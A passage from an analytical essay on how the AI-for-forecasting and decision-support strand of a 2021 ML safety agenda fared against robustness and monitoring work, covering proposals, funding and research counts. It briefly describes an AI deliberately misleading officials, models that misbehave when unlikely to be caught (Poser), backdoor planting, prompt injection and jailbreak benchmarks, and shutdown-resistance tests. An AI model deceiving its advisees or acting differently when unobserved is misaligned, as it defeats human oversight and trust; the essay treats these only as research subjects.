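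*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the mediator also cannot correct a false belief that everyone shares, because it looks for common ground among people who already know the issue and does not inform them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as claims that people accept for the sake of the conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A useful output might be that a group agrees on one point but still disagrees on another, which gives it an agenda for its next meeting. Diplomats negotiating a joint statement do something similar, but they may lie about their positions, which British volunteers discussing public policy have little reason to do.

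Time is another limit. *Habermolt* notes that such a system can summarise thousands of opinions, but that participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It explores using AI representatives to deliberate on people's behalf. A cabinet that delegated its deliberation in a crisis would save time, but ministers would lose a discussion that might have changed their minds.

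### Do governments use forecasts?

The best-documented government-related programme used human forecasters rather than machines. The Forecasting Initiative at RAND, an American policy research organisation, collected 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people on geopolitics, technology and policy. It began at Georgetown University as Foretell, one of the sources of Autocast's questions, then moved to the University of Maryland and later to RAND. The programme has ended, and RAND keeps its website as an archive.

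According to RAND's overview for 2024, the programme helped a US government stakeholder collect predictions on security hotspots around the world, and there were plans to use forecasts about Africa in published commentaries. The archive preserves forecasters' accuracy rankings and each question's history, but neither would show whether an official read a forecast and acted differently. The machine-forecasting start-up Mantic has worked for the British government, which is evidence of demand for the service but doesn't show that it changed a decision.

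In 1951 American intelligence called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When the CIA's Sherman Kent asked the colleagues who had approved those words what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A numerical probability would have removed the ambiguity. In 1990 another American estimate clearly and correctly predicted that Yugoslavia would soon break apart, but it had little effect on policy because Washington was preoccupied with Iraq and the Soviet Union. A better probability estimate would not have changed that.

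Several organisations are trying to bring forecasts to decision-makers. The RAND paper *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes fitting forecasting to the structured techniques that intelligence analysts already use. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* reviews the evidence on what makes forecasts accurate and treats their adoption in government as a discussion that has yet to start.

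*Collaborative Intelligence*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation, makes the most concrete recommendations. It proposes putting forecasts into regular intelligence briefings, training senior leaders to interpret them and giving policymakers a simple way to request them. It also suggests that forecasts could bring out concerns that people hesitate to raise in front of their superiors. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly wanted an advisory system to raise overlooked considerations, though in the FAS proposal these would come from junior colleagues.

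FAS also recommends reviewing how forecasts influenced decisions and what those decisions led to. Neither the trials of forecasters nor RAND's archive includes such a record, and none of this work has measured whether institutions act differently because they have machine forecasts. Wars are too rare for a useful comparison, but foreign ministries often revise travel warnings and embassy staffing. A ministry could give machine forecasts to a randomly chosen half of its country desks, then compare how early each half acted before trouble began and how often it acted when no trouble followed.

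## Where did the idea reappear under other names?

From 2024, people worried about catastrophic risks from AI revived the aim of the epistemics strand under names such as "AI for epistemics" and "AI for human reasoning". Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they wanted AI to help people form accurate beliefs and make good decisions. But they worried mainly about people misreading AI, rather than about governments misreading each other in a crisis, which was the main concern of the 2021 agenda.

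The idea reappeared as "AI for epistemics" in Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Finnveden thinks people should prepare for AI that can do almost every economically useful task, including research, forecasting and telling people what is going on. What a society believes would then depend heavily on how its AI systems gather information and pass it on.

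### Unforced errors

Finnveden thinks that most of the risk of AI taking control away from people comes from "unforced errors". Few powerful people want that outcome, but many of them underestimate its probability. He writes that his own estimate of the risk would fall by more than half if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it. The 2021 agenda argued less directly, by way of wars and weapons programmes. Finnveden's estimate is a personal judgement, and he gives no derivation.

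Accurate beliefs also would not prevent every error of this kind. Suppose two companies can each race ahead by skipping safety work. Each company that races adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which both would lose 100 units, so its racing makes each of them lose 5 units on average. A company that races alone also takes 10 units of business from the other. If its rival holds back, a company gains 10 − 5 = 5 units by racing and nothing by holding back. If its rival races, it loses 10 units by racing and 15 by holding back. Both companies therefore race and lose 10 units each, although both know the exact odds.

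Finnveden also has to show that early work would have lasting effects, since otherwise people could wait for better AI. He argues that poor epistemics can perpetuate themselves, because people with poor methods can't easily tell which new methods are better. He also argues that people may be more willing to support a truth-finding method before they know what the results will be. A political party might help fund an impartial system if it expects the results to support its policies, but oppose the same system once the results contradict them. Finnveden considers these arguments less solid than his case that the topic matters.

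### Understanding and building

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika asked whether a project improves safety by more than general progress in AI would. Finnveden instead compares how useful AI is for understanding the world (including forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy) with how useful it is for building new technology (including coding, AI research and biotechnology). He suspects, but isn't confident, that it would be good for the first to get ahead of the second, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands.

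He gives several reasons to think that researchers could advance one without the other. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a strategist may wait years to find out whether she was right. Engineers can more often use precise mathematical models and divide a problem into specialised parts, while people who study policy have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias.

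Despite these differences, forecasting ability has so far risen closely with general ability, as results from ForecastBench showed. Finnveden anticipated much of this problem and advised people to avoid work that more computing power would make redundant or that companies had strong reasons to do anyway. In August 2024 he recommended getting AI to write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions, and by the end of 2025 Chandak and colleagues had trained a model on questions written this way. Start-ups and hedge funds now compete to improve short-range forecasts, so his own rule would probably steer safety researchers towards other problems.

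One such problem is long-range forecasting, which Finnveden would study with "past-casting", a more ambitious version of the historical test in the 2021 agenda. Ideally, someone would train a capable model without any data from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. A developer could train a model on text in order of date, oldest first, and save copies along the way. Each copy would then have learned only from text up to its own date. The developer would have to choose this method before an expensive training run, and it might make the model less capable, so Finnveden wants small trials first. Dating a new document too early is worse than dating an old one too late, because the model may learn the answer instead of just missing a little evidence.

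Finnveden also considers a danger that the 2021 proposal for advisory tools left out, which is that an AI with aims of its own might mislead officials on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that officials would follow an honest system when it was wrong. Finnveden suggests that testers should make an AI as subtly misleading as possible about events a few months away and see whether the people it advises notice. If they don't, they should assume that such an AI could also deceive them about the more distant future, where nobody can check the answers in time.

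### Speeding up some uses of AI

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, extend the argument from epistemics to other protective uses of AI, and argue that people should speed these up instead of waiting for companies to supply them. They group the most promising uses into three clusters:

- **Epistemic tools** include AI forecasters, fact-checkers and help with moral and philosophical questions.
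- **Coordination tools** help groups negotiate, verify treaties and monitor dangerous activities without exposing private information.
- **Tools for specific risks** include automated research on AI safety, stronger information security and systems that detect new pandemic viruses.

The clusters resemble the problems that Hendrycks and his co-authors had placed under systemic safety by 2022: epistemics, cooperative AI and cyberdefence. The coordination tools address the race between the two companies above, which forecasts alone could not stop. For example, a negotiating system could ask each company in confidence how long it would agree to pause and on what conditions, then reveal only the terms that suit both.

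Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could get an important tool built decades sooner, because the market eventually supplies most valuable products. They think speeding one up by months is possible, or even by years if companies have little reason to build it. They also think a short lead could matter a great deal when AI is advancing quickly, because a protective tool might then arrive before the danger it protects against.

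A simple model shows when this works. Suppose a tool and the danger it guards against are expected at the same time, and the gap between their arrivals is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 months. The tool then has a 50% chance of arriving first. Bringing it forward by three months raises that chance to about 60%. If the tool would otherwise arrive two years late on average, the same effort raises its chance only from about 2% to 4%. If the effort also brings the danger forward by three months, the chance doesn't change.

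The argument suits information security well because defenders want to find a flaw before attackers do. Forecasting has no single danger to get ahead of, though persuasive AI may come closest. Finnveden accordingly wants AI to be better at persuading people of true claims than of arbitrary ones.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several ways to speed up a tool's development and use. Developers can collect training data, create tests for companies to aim at, or build software around existing models. Supporters can persuade AI companies and governments to spend computing power on the tool, or remove obstacles to its use, such as an awkward interface or a lack of trust. They suggest that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on such tools, and that more than half might reasonably do so later.

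### Objections to speeding things up

One worry is that this work would hasten dangerous AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, reply that a negotiation tool, for instance, has little to do with the core of AI progress. It might attract investment to AI, but it would also draw talented people away from other AI work. They concede that some tools would speed up AI in general, and say that supporters should count this as a downside. Forecasting seems more open to this objection than negotiation, since forecasting skills are also useful for research.

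Companies with more money may also build the same tools, which would make the effort pointless. Politicians and executives would pay for better predictions, and firms negotiating mergers would pay for help, so a critic could accept the general argument and still prefer to automate AI safety research, which has fewer commercial buyers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer that the market may take a year or two to adjust, and that people can choose tools it neglects. Metaculus and Alexander estimate that specialised forecasting software has been worth six to nine months of general progress. That is enough to matter if those months fall during a crisis over AI, but a developer can't know in advance when they will fall.

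Tools built around today's models may also soon become obsolete, as older translation software did when deep learning arrived. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore prefer good datasets, which stay useful when models change, and projects that bring benefits soon.

Some of the tools could do harm even if they worked perfectly. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that better coordination could help a small group seize power, and that tools for making binding commitments could lead to a race to extort others with credible threats.

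### The fellowship and its tools

In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation advertised its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* to recruit people to build such tools. The 12-week programme in the San Francisco Bay Area was somewhere between a research fellowship and a start-up incubator. Fellows would explore possible applications, build roadmaps and prototypes, and present them to potential funders at the end. The foundation feared that leaders would lose their bearings amid rapid change, misunderstand their situation or fail to act together. It thought better tools could make races less intense and prevent catastrophic errors of judgement.

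The Future of Life Institute's January 2026 podcast episode *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better (with Oly Sourbut)* covers the types of tool that interest the foundation. Sourbut, a researcher there, discusses collective fact-checking, scenario planning and standards for honest reasoning by AI.

A natural model for collective fact-checking is Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users attach corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide, so X estimates how helpful a note is apart from its appeal to one side. In simplified form, the system predicts each rating as

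rating = *b* + *h* + *f* × *g*,

where *b* is the usual level of ratings, *h* is the note's general helpfulness, *f* is the rater's position on the main line of disagreement and *g* is the note's own slant. The system works out all of these from the ratings, without asking anyone about politics. It publishes a note when *h* is above roughly 0.4.

Suppose *b* is 0.2, and raters stand at +1 or −1. If everyone on one side rates a note 1 and everyone on the other rates it 0, the best fit is *h* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, so the note stays hidden. This holds even if the side that rated it 1 supplies 90% of the ratings, giving it an average of 0.9. A note that averages 0.8 on both sides has *h* = 0.6 and appears.

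Developers have proposed using AI to extend this process to any sentence on the web, with language models as the raters. One prototype adds simulated participants with diverse views, who suggest statements and vote on them. This would be much faster than waiting for volunteers, but agreement among simulated people is weaker evidence than agreement among real ones. If one model plays both a conservative and a socialist, they share that model's mistakes and disagree only as the model expects them to. A test would need to compare the notes that simulated and real raters choose.

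Another prototype looks for problems in scientific papers that might justify a retraction. Its developers ran it on 100 papers. That is more testing than a demonstration on one or two chosen examples, but it is too few papers to learn much about a rare problem. If one paper in 500 deserved to be retracted, a random sample of 100 would contain no such papers about 82% of the time, and any paper flagged in such a sample would be a false alarm.

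A scenario-planning tool takes a possible decision and describes what might follow from it. A minister considering limits on chip exports might ask for several plausible outcomes, the early signs of each and the responses open to her. Such a tool is similar to the advisory tool in the 2021 agenda and just as hard to test.

A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter suggested that all these projects should share a separate language model whose training data anyone could inspect, because otherwise people could not trust that the model was free of subtle bias. Publishing the data would help outsiders look for bias, but few could check that much text, and a model can be biased even when its data are public.

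### Systemic safety in Britain

The British government uses the term "systemic AI safety" for something different from the 2021 agenda's "systemic safety". The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) defines it as safeguarding societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of deploying AI, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to use ML to make the surroundings of ML systems safer. A system that helped ministers foresee an ordinary border war would count as systemic safety in the 2021 sense, but probably not in the institute's.

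The AI Security Institute, which took that name in February 2025, uses misinformation to illustrate its approach in *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*. The programme covers finding ways to help people trust legitimate content, but not training a model to make fewer false statements. Some of the other examples are closer to the 2021 agenda, such as scenario analysis, automated defences against cyberattacks and research on people who rely on AI too much or too little.

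More than 300 groups applied to the AI Security Institute for seed grants, and it chose 20 projects. Judging by the titles in *Strengthening AI Resilience*, none is about forecasting world events or advising national leaders. The nearest to the epistemics strand are an Alan Turing Institute study of AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and an Oxford-led project on AI agents that assess the truth of information. Both concern crises or public debates that go wrong because people believe false information. The institute said in 2024 that the results would help it choose projects for a second phase, but it had not yet announced the details.

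### Who the tools are for, and where the ideas came from

| Source | Main concern | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 agenda | Rash decisions in international crises | Political leaders and military commanders |
| Finnveden | Poor decisions as AI takes over most work | AI companies and governments first, with access for others |
| Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt | Failure to foresee dangers or agree on a response | Companies, states and people working on existential risk |
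| Future of Life Foundation | Disorientation and failure to coordinate | Leaders, other decision-makers and the public |
| AI Security Institute | Harm to society from the spread of AI | Officials, regulators and professionals |

The newer writers still want to reach governments, but they no longer assume that a government should be the only one with the tool. Finnveden wants opposition parties to get powerful epistemic AI at about the same time as governments and AI companies, so that they can check each other's use of it. A commander in a crisis could hardly share secret forecasts that widely. Finnveden also guesses that developers should improve their tools elsewhere before offering them to governments, because working with officials is slow.

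None of these groups presents its work as a continuation of the 2021 agenda. Finnveden's list of previous work, which he calls incomplete, includes Halawi and colleagues' forecasting system but not the agenda, although Steinhardt co-wrote the agenda and helped build the system three years later. Finnveden credits many of his ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt refer readers to Finnveden for epistemics, and in their appendices they connect their proposal to "differential technological development", an older idea of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The AI Security Institute draws on safety engineering and research on AI's effects on society.

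The newer groups influenced each other more visibly. For example, the Future of Life Foundation supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the essay, which appeared a few months before the fellowship began. The groups probably reached the idea largely independently of the 2021 agenda, although people in such a small field may have absorbed it from the agenda without citing it. A count of papers that cite the agenda would miss most of this work.

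## How much less work and money did the strand attract?

In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika gave improved epistemics their highest neglectedness score and adversarial robustness their lowest, which implies that the epistemics strand had attracted far less work. Later counts support this for projects described as safety work by their makers, but not for forecasting research as a whole, which many people do for other reasons. The counts are too incomplete to show how many times larger one area is than another.

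### Two rules for counting

A narrow count includes only work that its makers present as a way to improve safety through better forecasts, beliefs or decisions. It includes Autocast, because Zou and colleagues explained how it might reduce existential risk, and FiveThirtyNine, the forecasting bot from the Center for AI Safety. A broad count includes all research on forecasting with language models and all AI systems that help people decide. It adds Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and the hundreds of bots on Metaculus. Taken literally, it also includes the system that predicted a bakery's sales, so it gives an upper limit on the strand's size, not an estimate.

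Some projects are hard to classify. Halawi and colleagues wanted their forecasting system to inform institutions' decisions, and did not give AI safety as their main reason. Yet Finnveden, in his essay for Forethought, lists it as earlier work on AI for epistemics, alongside the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus's bot tournaments, and a paper by Schoenegger, Tetlock and others on combining several models' forecasts. All of these count if the narrow rule goes by what people who care about safety find useful, but most don't if it goes by the builders' stated reasons.

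The line between this strand and commercial forecasting is also unclear in the ML Safety Newsletter, which introduced readers to Prophet Arena, a benchmark on which models forecast events in politics, technology, finance and popular culture before they happen. Its leaderboards rank models by calibration and by profit, both of which would matter to a trader at least as much as to a government.

### What the maps of safety research leave out

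The most detailed recent survey of the field is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The reviewers divided work from the year to 30 November 2025 into about 70 agendas, each a group of projects with similar methods or aims. For many agendas, they estimated how many people work on them full time and listed the main papers and posts. They spent only about two hours on each entry.

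No agenda on the list covers epistemics, but the reviewers may not have looked for such work. Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work to keep future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects, and deliberately leaves out policy, misuse, automated cybersecurity and "resilience and indirect risk". The epistemics strand would reduce risk almost entirely indirectly, for example by making a war less likely. The other original problem in systemic safety, machine learning for cyberdefence, also falls outside the review.

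The search method would also have missed much of this work. According to *Methodology*, the reviewers collected preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, posts on two forums, and several people's lists of links. A forecasting paper that used none of those phrases would be included only if one of the 120 wrote it or it was on one of the lists. A search for "forecasting" would also mislead, because safety researchers often use the word for predictions about AI itself. Two papers in the review have the word in their titles but are about predicting how language models will behave or how capable they will become.

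The review lists several people from the 2021 agenda under other headings. Steinhardt appears under training methods and in-context learning (how models pick up a task from examples in a prompt), Hendrycks under the values that models express, and Carlini under red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses). These listings don't show that Steinhardt or Hendrycks had lost interest in forecasting, because the review had no heading for their forecasting work.

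### How large robustness and monitoring are

Arb Research estimates that at least 100 people work full time on red-teaming and lists 57 outputs. It gives the same staff estimate for safeguards such as filters that catch attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers, but lists only 6 outputs. For chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, it estimates 10 to 100 staff and lists 17 outputs.

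These headings match the 2021 areas only loosely. For example, the red-teaming list includes tests of whether models resist shutdown, which fit more naturally under alignment. Safeguards could count as either robustness or monitoring. The staff estimates also can't be added together, because the same people can appear under several agendas.

Agendas also rank differently by output than by staff. Safeguards has at least 100 people and 6 outputs, while an agenda called "Aligning what?" has 5 to 10 people and 13 outputs. Companies employ many of the people who build safeguards and probably publish little of their work. The review also counts a blog post the same as a large experiment.

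"Aligning what?" is one of the closest agendas in the review to the epistemics strand. Its researchers want to align institutions, markets and cultures that involve AI, as well as individual models. This would include a cabinet that takes advice from an AI, but the work is mostly theory about what such a system aims at, not whether its forecasts are right. A neighbouring agenda, "Aligned to who?", has 9 outputs, among them *Democratic AI is Possible*, the source of one objection to AI mediators. Even if everyone working on "Aligning what?" counted towards the epistemics strand, the total would be far below the estimate for red-teaming, but counting them would stretch the category too far to give a meaningful ratio.

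Some topics inside the larger areas are also small. Attackers can use data poisoning to plant the backdoors that the 2021 agenda discussed under monitoring, and defence against it has 5 to 20 staff and 3 outputs. In 2022 Hendrycks and his co-author wrote that only a handful of people were working on keeping AI systems from seeking power, and that nobody was working on using AI for moral philosophy research. The epistemics strand was one of several small topics, and it looks unusually small mainly in comparison with the largest ones.

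### How far to trust a count of papers

The number of papers a review finds depends heavily on how hard the reviewers look. Arb Research's annual review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The reviewers put the field's growth at about 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to only about 360. They say they looked harder, which probably explains most of the rise. Finnveden called his list of work on epistemics incomplete, so any difference between its length and the 57 outputs for red-teaming would mostly reflect how thorough each search was.

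The review also contains errors. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* pointed out that all three outputs listed under one agenda had titles that a language model had apparently made up, although the links led to real work. The red-teaming list includes one paper twice. Such mistakes hardly affect a comparison between 57 outputs and 17, but they could make an agenda with only three or four outputs look much larger or smaller than it is.

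### A career adviser's count

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that address pressing global problems, has a category for the strand, but has changed it. According to its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it removed its older entry on improving institutional decision making in June 2025. It gave simplicity and clarity as its reasons and removed two other "meta" problems at the same time, so the removal is weak evidence that it had come to think the topic unimportant. Its website now lists "AI-enhanced decision making" among its "emerging priorities", alongside space governance and the moral status of digital minds, rather than among its "core problems", which include power-seeking AI and great power conflict.

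Qureshi (2025), in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, comes closest to a published count under the narrow rule. She writes for 80,000 Hours that "only a handful of projects" are building AI tools of this kind. Concrete jobs are also scarce, so someone who wants to work in the area may have to found a project. Her article also covers tools for negotiating and verifying agreements, so the number for epistemic tools alone should be smaller. However, she draws extensively on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's essay, and both texts argue for more work in the area, so her "handful" is not independent evidence for their view that the area is neglected.

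Her figure also can't apply to the broad rule, which includes the forecasters that start-ups and hedge funds build. Qureshi recognises that companies may build forecasting tools for trading anyway, but sees much less commercial pressure to make AI good at predicting other things.

Qureshi would like perhaps a few hundred more people to join the area. That would be a large addition, since organisations devoted to AI safety employed very roughly 1,100 people in 2025, about 600 of them in technical work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be building such tools, which would be about 330 of those 1,100. Qureshi describes them as more optimistic than 80,000 Hours about how many people the area can use, but the near-term numbers are close. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's figure could be well above 330, though, because the staff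 estimate leaves out many academics who work on safety and the 30% also applies to people who work on other existential risks.

### SafeBench

SafeBench, the Center for AI Safety's prize contest for safety benchmarks, allows a closer comparison of the 2021 agenda's four areas, because people working on any of them could enter under the same rules. It opened on 25 March 2024 and closed on 25 February 2025, and the Center announced the winners that April. Hendrycks was one of the four judges.

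The first three categories were robustness, monitoring and alignment. The fourth was "Safety Applications", which the Center for AI Safety defined as using ML "to address broader risks related to how ML systems are handled". The 2021 agenda had described systemic safety in almost the same words, so a benchmark for forecasts or for advice to leaders would have belonged in this category, though the Center mentioned neither in its definition.

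The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported nearly 100 entries. The Center said robustness was the most popular category and described all four categories as "well-represented" among both the entries and the winners. It published no numbers by category. If each entry went into one category, the largest category had at least a quarter of them, or about 25.

The judges gave three first prizes of $50,000 and five second prizes of $20,000, which makes $250,000 in all:

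- **Cybench** ($50,000) has 40 professional-level hacking exercises from security competitions. The American and British AI safety institutes and the AI company Anthropic have used it to test leading models.
- **AgentDojo** ($50,000) tests whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. It has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases.
- **BackdoorLLM** ($50,000) compares eight ways of planting hidden triggers in a language model, in more than 200 experiments.
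- **CVE-Bench** ($20,000) tests whether agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications.
- **JailBreakV** ($20,000) tests whether tricks that make text-only models break their rules also work on models that take images.
- **Poser** ($20,000) has 324 pairs of models. One of each pair behaves well, and the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught. The task is to tell them apart by their internal workings.
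- **The Situational Awareness Dataset** ($20,000) has more than 13,000 questions on what models know about themselves and their circumstances.
- **BioLP-bench** ($20,000) tests whether models can find and correct mistakes in biological laboratory protocols.

None of the eight benchmarks is about forecasting world events or helping people make decisions. The Situational Awareness Dataset comes closest, because it tests whether a model can predict its own behaviour. Three benchmarks about attacks on models (AgentDojo, BackdoorLLM and JailBreakV) received $120,000, almost half the money, and the two hacking benchmarks received another $70,000.

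The Center did not say which category each winner belonged to, but if Safety Applications was well represented, the hacking benchmarks are the most likely to have been in it. Cybersecurity and decision-making were the two halves of systemic safety in 2021, so in that case only the cybersecurity half won prizes. However, the 2021 agenda called for clearly defensive tools, whereas Cybench and CVE-Bench measure how well models attack.

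The absence of a forecasting benchmark among the eight winners is only weak evidence that the strand attracted little work. If a twelfth of the entries had concerned the strand, in line with its place as one of the agenda's twelve problems, and the judges had picked winners at random, there would have been about a 50% chance that no winner concerned it, since (11/12)⁸ ≈ 0.50. The Center's announcements describe only the winners, so the other entries may have included forecasting benchmarks.

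The rules also put a forecasting benchmark at a disadvantage. Entries had to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", so that people could make progress on the benchmark without making AI more capable in general. On ForecastBench, which came out while SafeBench was open, models' scores closely follow their general ability, so its developers could hardly have met this condition, even though good forecasts might be useful to a government.

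### Money

Arb Research doesn't compile public funding figures, and large calls for proposals usually span many topics. In one call listed in its review, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered $40 million for technical AI safety across 21 research areas. An equal split would give each area about $1.9 million, though a funder has no reason to divide its money that way. Open Philanthropy was also the main philanthropic supporter of ForecastBench, so it funded work under both the narrow definition of technical safety and the broad rule for forecasting.

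Funding varies considerably even within alignment, as the smaller sums in the review show. Research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad habit starts to misbehave more generally, received more than $1 million from Coefficient Giving. The Center for AI Safety, whose researchers study the values that models express, received $289,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

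Prizes are easier to compare, and they don't favour robustness. Autocast's organisers advertised $625,000 in 2022, two and a half times what SafeBench gave its eight winners in total. The Center's circle therefore offered more for forecasting than for safety benchmarks of every kind, but while SafeBench announced its awards, Autocast has no known winner.

Metaculus offers $175,000 a year in prizes to people who build forecasting bots, which over two years is more than SafeBench gave to all its winners. However, Metaculus now promotes the tournaments mainly for reasons other than safety. Investors have also put at least $15 million into the four start-ups in the Metaculus Cup. That money isn't comparable with a grant because investors expect a return, but it pays for the same sort of engineering.

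The table compares these figures. A blank means that the figure is missing from all of these counts, not that it is zero.

| Measure | Robustness | Monitoring | Epistemics, narrow rule | Forecasting and decision support, broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff, estimated by Arb Research | Red-teaming 100+; safeguards 100+ | Chain-of-thought monitoring 10–100 | | |
| Outputs listed by Arb Research | Red-teaming 57; safeguards 6 | Chain-of-thought monitoring 17 | | |
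| Projects, according to Qureshi | | | "Only a handful", including coordination tools | |
| Bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament | | | | 274 |
| SafeBench entries | Most of any category | "Well-represented" | | |
| SafeBench winners | | | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Prize money | Share of $250,000 (SafeBench) | Share of $250,000 (SafeBench) | $625,000 offered, no known payment (Autocast) | $175,000 a year (Metaculus) |

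The last column makes the strand look larger than it is, because nearly all of the work it counts is forecasting. The 274 bots also come from fewer than 274 developers, since some developers enter several and Metaculus runs some itself. Leaving aside business software, there is little work on decision support even under the broad rule: a few trials of people forecasting with chatbots, some simulated wars and some work on AI mediators. The British systemic safety grants seem to add nothing to this list. The narrow and broad counts therefore differ a great deal for the forecasting half of the 2021 proposal, and much less for the half on advice.

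People trying to build the field did not think it was short of money. Notes from an AI-for-epistemics hackathon and workshop, posted on the prediction-market site Manifold, call funders "less of a problem compared to other nascent fields", given Open Philanthropy's money and the Future of Life Foundation's interest, and add that "we just don't have shovel-ready uses for it". These are informal remarks by people who wanted the field to grow, and they concern potential funding, not grants already made. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* similarly suggests that the field lacked development work. It says that many useful tools could probably run on existing language models if people put serious effort into developing them, whereas two years earlier weak models had been the main obstacle.

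## Why did the strand attract less than robustness and monitoring?

Part of the gap existed before anyone proposed the strand. In 2022, Hendrycks and his co-author noted that one paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000 citations, while the most cited paper on anomaly detection, a monitoring problem, had slightly more than 1,000. The only current research they listed for epistemics was their own benchmark. Robustness therefore had supervisors, courses and a literature that a new topic lacked. This early lead can't fully explain what followed, though, because in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues also found "very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity", and that area then grew quickly.

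Six other explanations are plausible, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were right |
|---|---|
| ML researchers had no score to improve for decision support | Forecasting, which has a score, grows, while decision support stays small |
| Safety researchers feared making AI more capable | They avoid forecasting more than decision support, and some of them say so |
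| The proposers rated the problem modestly | Problems with higher ratings grow more |
| The strand depended on a few funders | Good projects go unfunded, and work stops when one grant-maker changes its mind |
| Researchers could not reach the intended users | Work advances where public questions or volunteers are enough, and stalls where it needs officials |
| Other fields absorbed the work | Companies, political scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction do it under other names |

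Funders and career advisers have publicly given some of their reasons. No robustness or monitoring researcher is known to have explained why they passed over the strand, so their motives can only be inferred from what they worked on.

### Why researchers follow a score

*Devising ML Metrics*, by Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, says that "metrics drive the ML field". They advise anyone who wants to popularise a new problem to turn it into a benchmark with one headline number. The test should be objective, and large enough to detect an improvement of one percentage point, which usually takes a few thousand examples. Readers should be able to see the scores for random guessing and for people. Current models should do badly, to leave room for progress. Hendrycks and Woodside think of these qualities as factors that multiply, so one serious defect can ruin an otherwise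 good benchmark.

Adversarial robustness, for example, is usually tested by letting an attacker change each pixel of a photograph slightly, often by no more than about 3% of its brightness range. The score is the share of photographs that the model still classifies correctly. A doctoral student can download the photographs, try a new defence and compare it with everyone else's without asking anyone's permission. This convenience also narrowed the research. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that someone trying to get past a copyright filter could rotate the image, and warned researchers not to concentrate too much on any one simplification. A year later, Hendrycks and his co-author still reported the criticism that most research used particular small changes to images and ignored more important attacks.

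Hendrycks has built several well-known benchmarks, so he has reason to think highly of them, but critics of benchmarks also consider them influential. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts that benchmarks perpetuate biases, exploit the workers who label the data and give large technology companies an advantage. It also calls their success as a driver of progress undeniable and the deep learning revolution of the 2010s inseparable from ImageNet.

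The two halves of the epistemics strand are a natural test because "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed both in the same section. Forecasting had the Brier score and a supply of questions that events would eventually settle, but it lacked some of the other qualities. Autocast's test set was too small to reveal a one-point improvement. Hendrycks and Woodside also advise against updating a benchmark often, but a forecasting benchmark has to keep changing its questions or models will learn the answers. Research on forecasting grew despite these problems.

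Decision support had no comparable score. The obvious substitute is an experiment with people, but the Center for AI Safety discourages using one as a benchmark because it is expensive and academics need approval from an ethics board. Hendrycks and Woodside add that relying on human judges suggests nobody has a clear idea of what good performance is.

Testing such tools can also require very large numbers of people. If 30% of officials made a rash decision in a simulated crisis and an advisory tool reduced this to 20%, an experiment would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a small refinement to the tool that lowered the rate from 30% to 29% would take about 33,000 people in each group. Researchers improve models' test scores largely through small refinements, and they could not work that way if each one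 needed an experiment of this size.

The lack of a metric does not fully explain the difference, however. Transparency research, the study of how models reach their answers, had no agreed metric in 2022 either. But Hendrycks and his co-author gave it their lowest score for neglectedness, because it had a large community and many funders. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had spent several tens of millions of dollars on it. They also gave it their lowest score for tractability, because it had repeatedly fallen short of its goals. The lack of a metric seems to have slowed progress on transparency without deterring researchers or funders.

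Decision support lacked a benchmark, but so did much of safety research. *Race to the Top*, a post that argues for building more benchmarks, describes them as ubiquitous in most of ML but still rare in AI safety. Decision support was more unusual in needing people other than researchers. A researcher can study transparency alone with a model and a computer, but studying whether advice improves decisions requires finding people who are making decisions.

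Forecasting did not attract many researchers immediately, even with a way to score progress. Autocast offered a dataset, a ranking and prizes in 2022, but the field became crowded only after language models were good enough to compete with people.

### What happened to machine learning for cybersecurity

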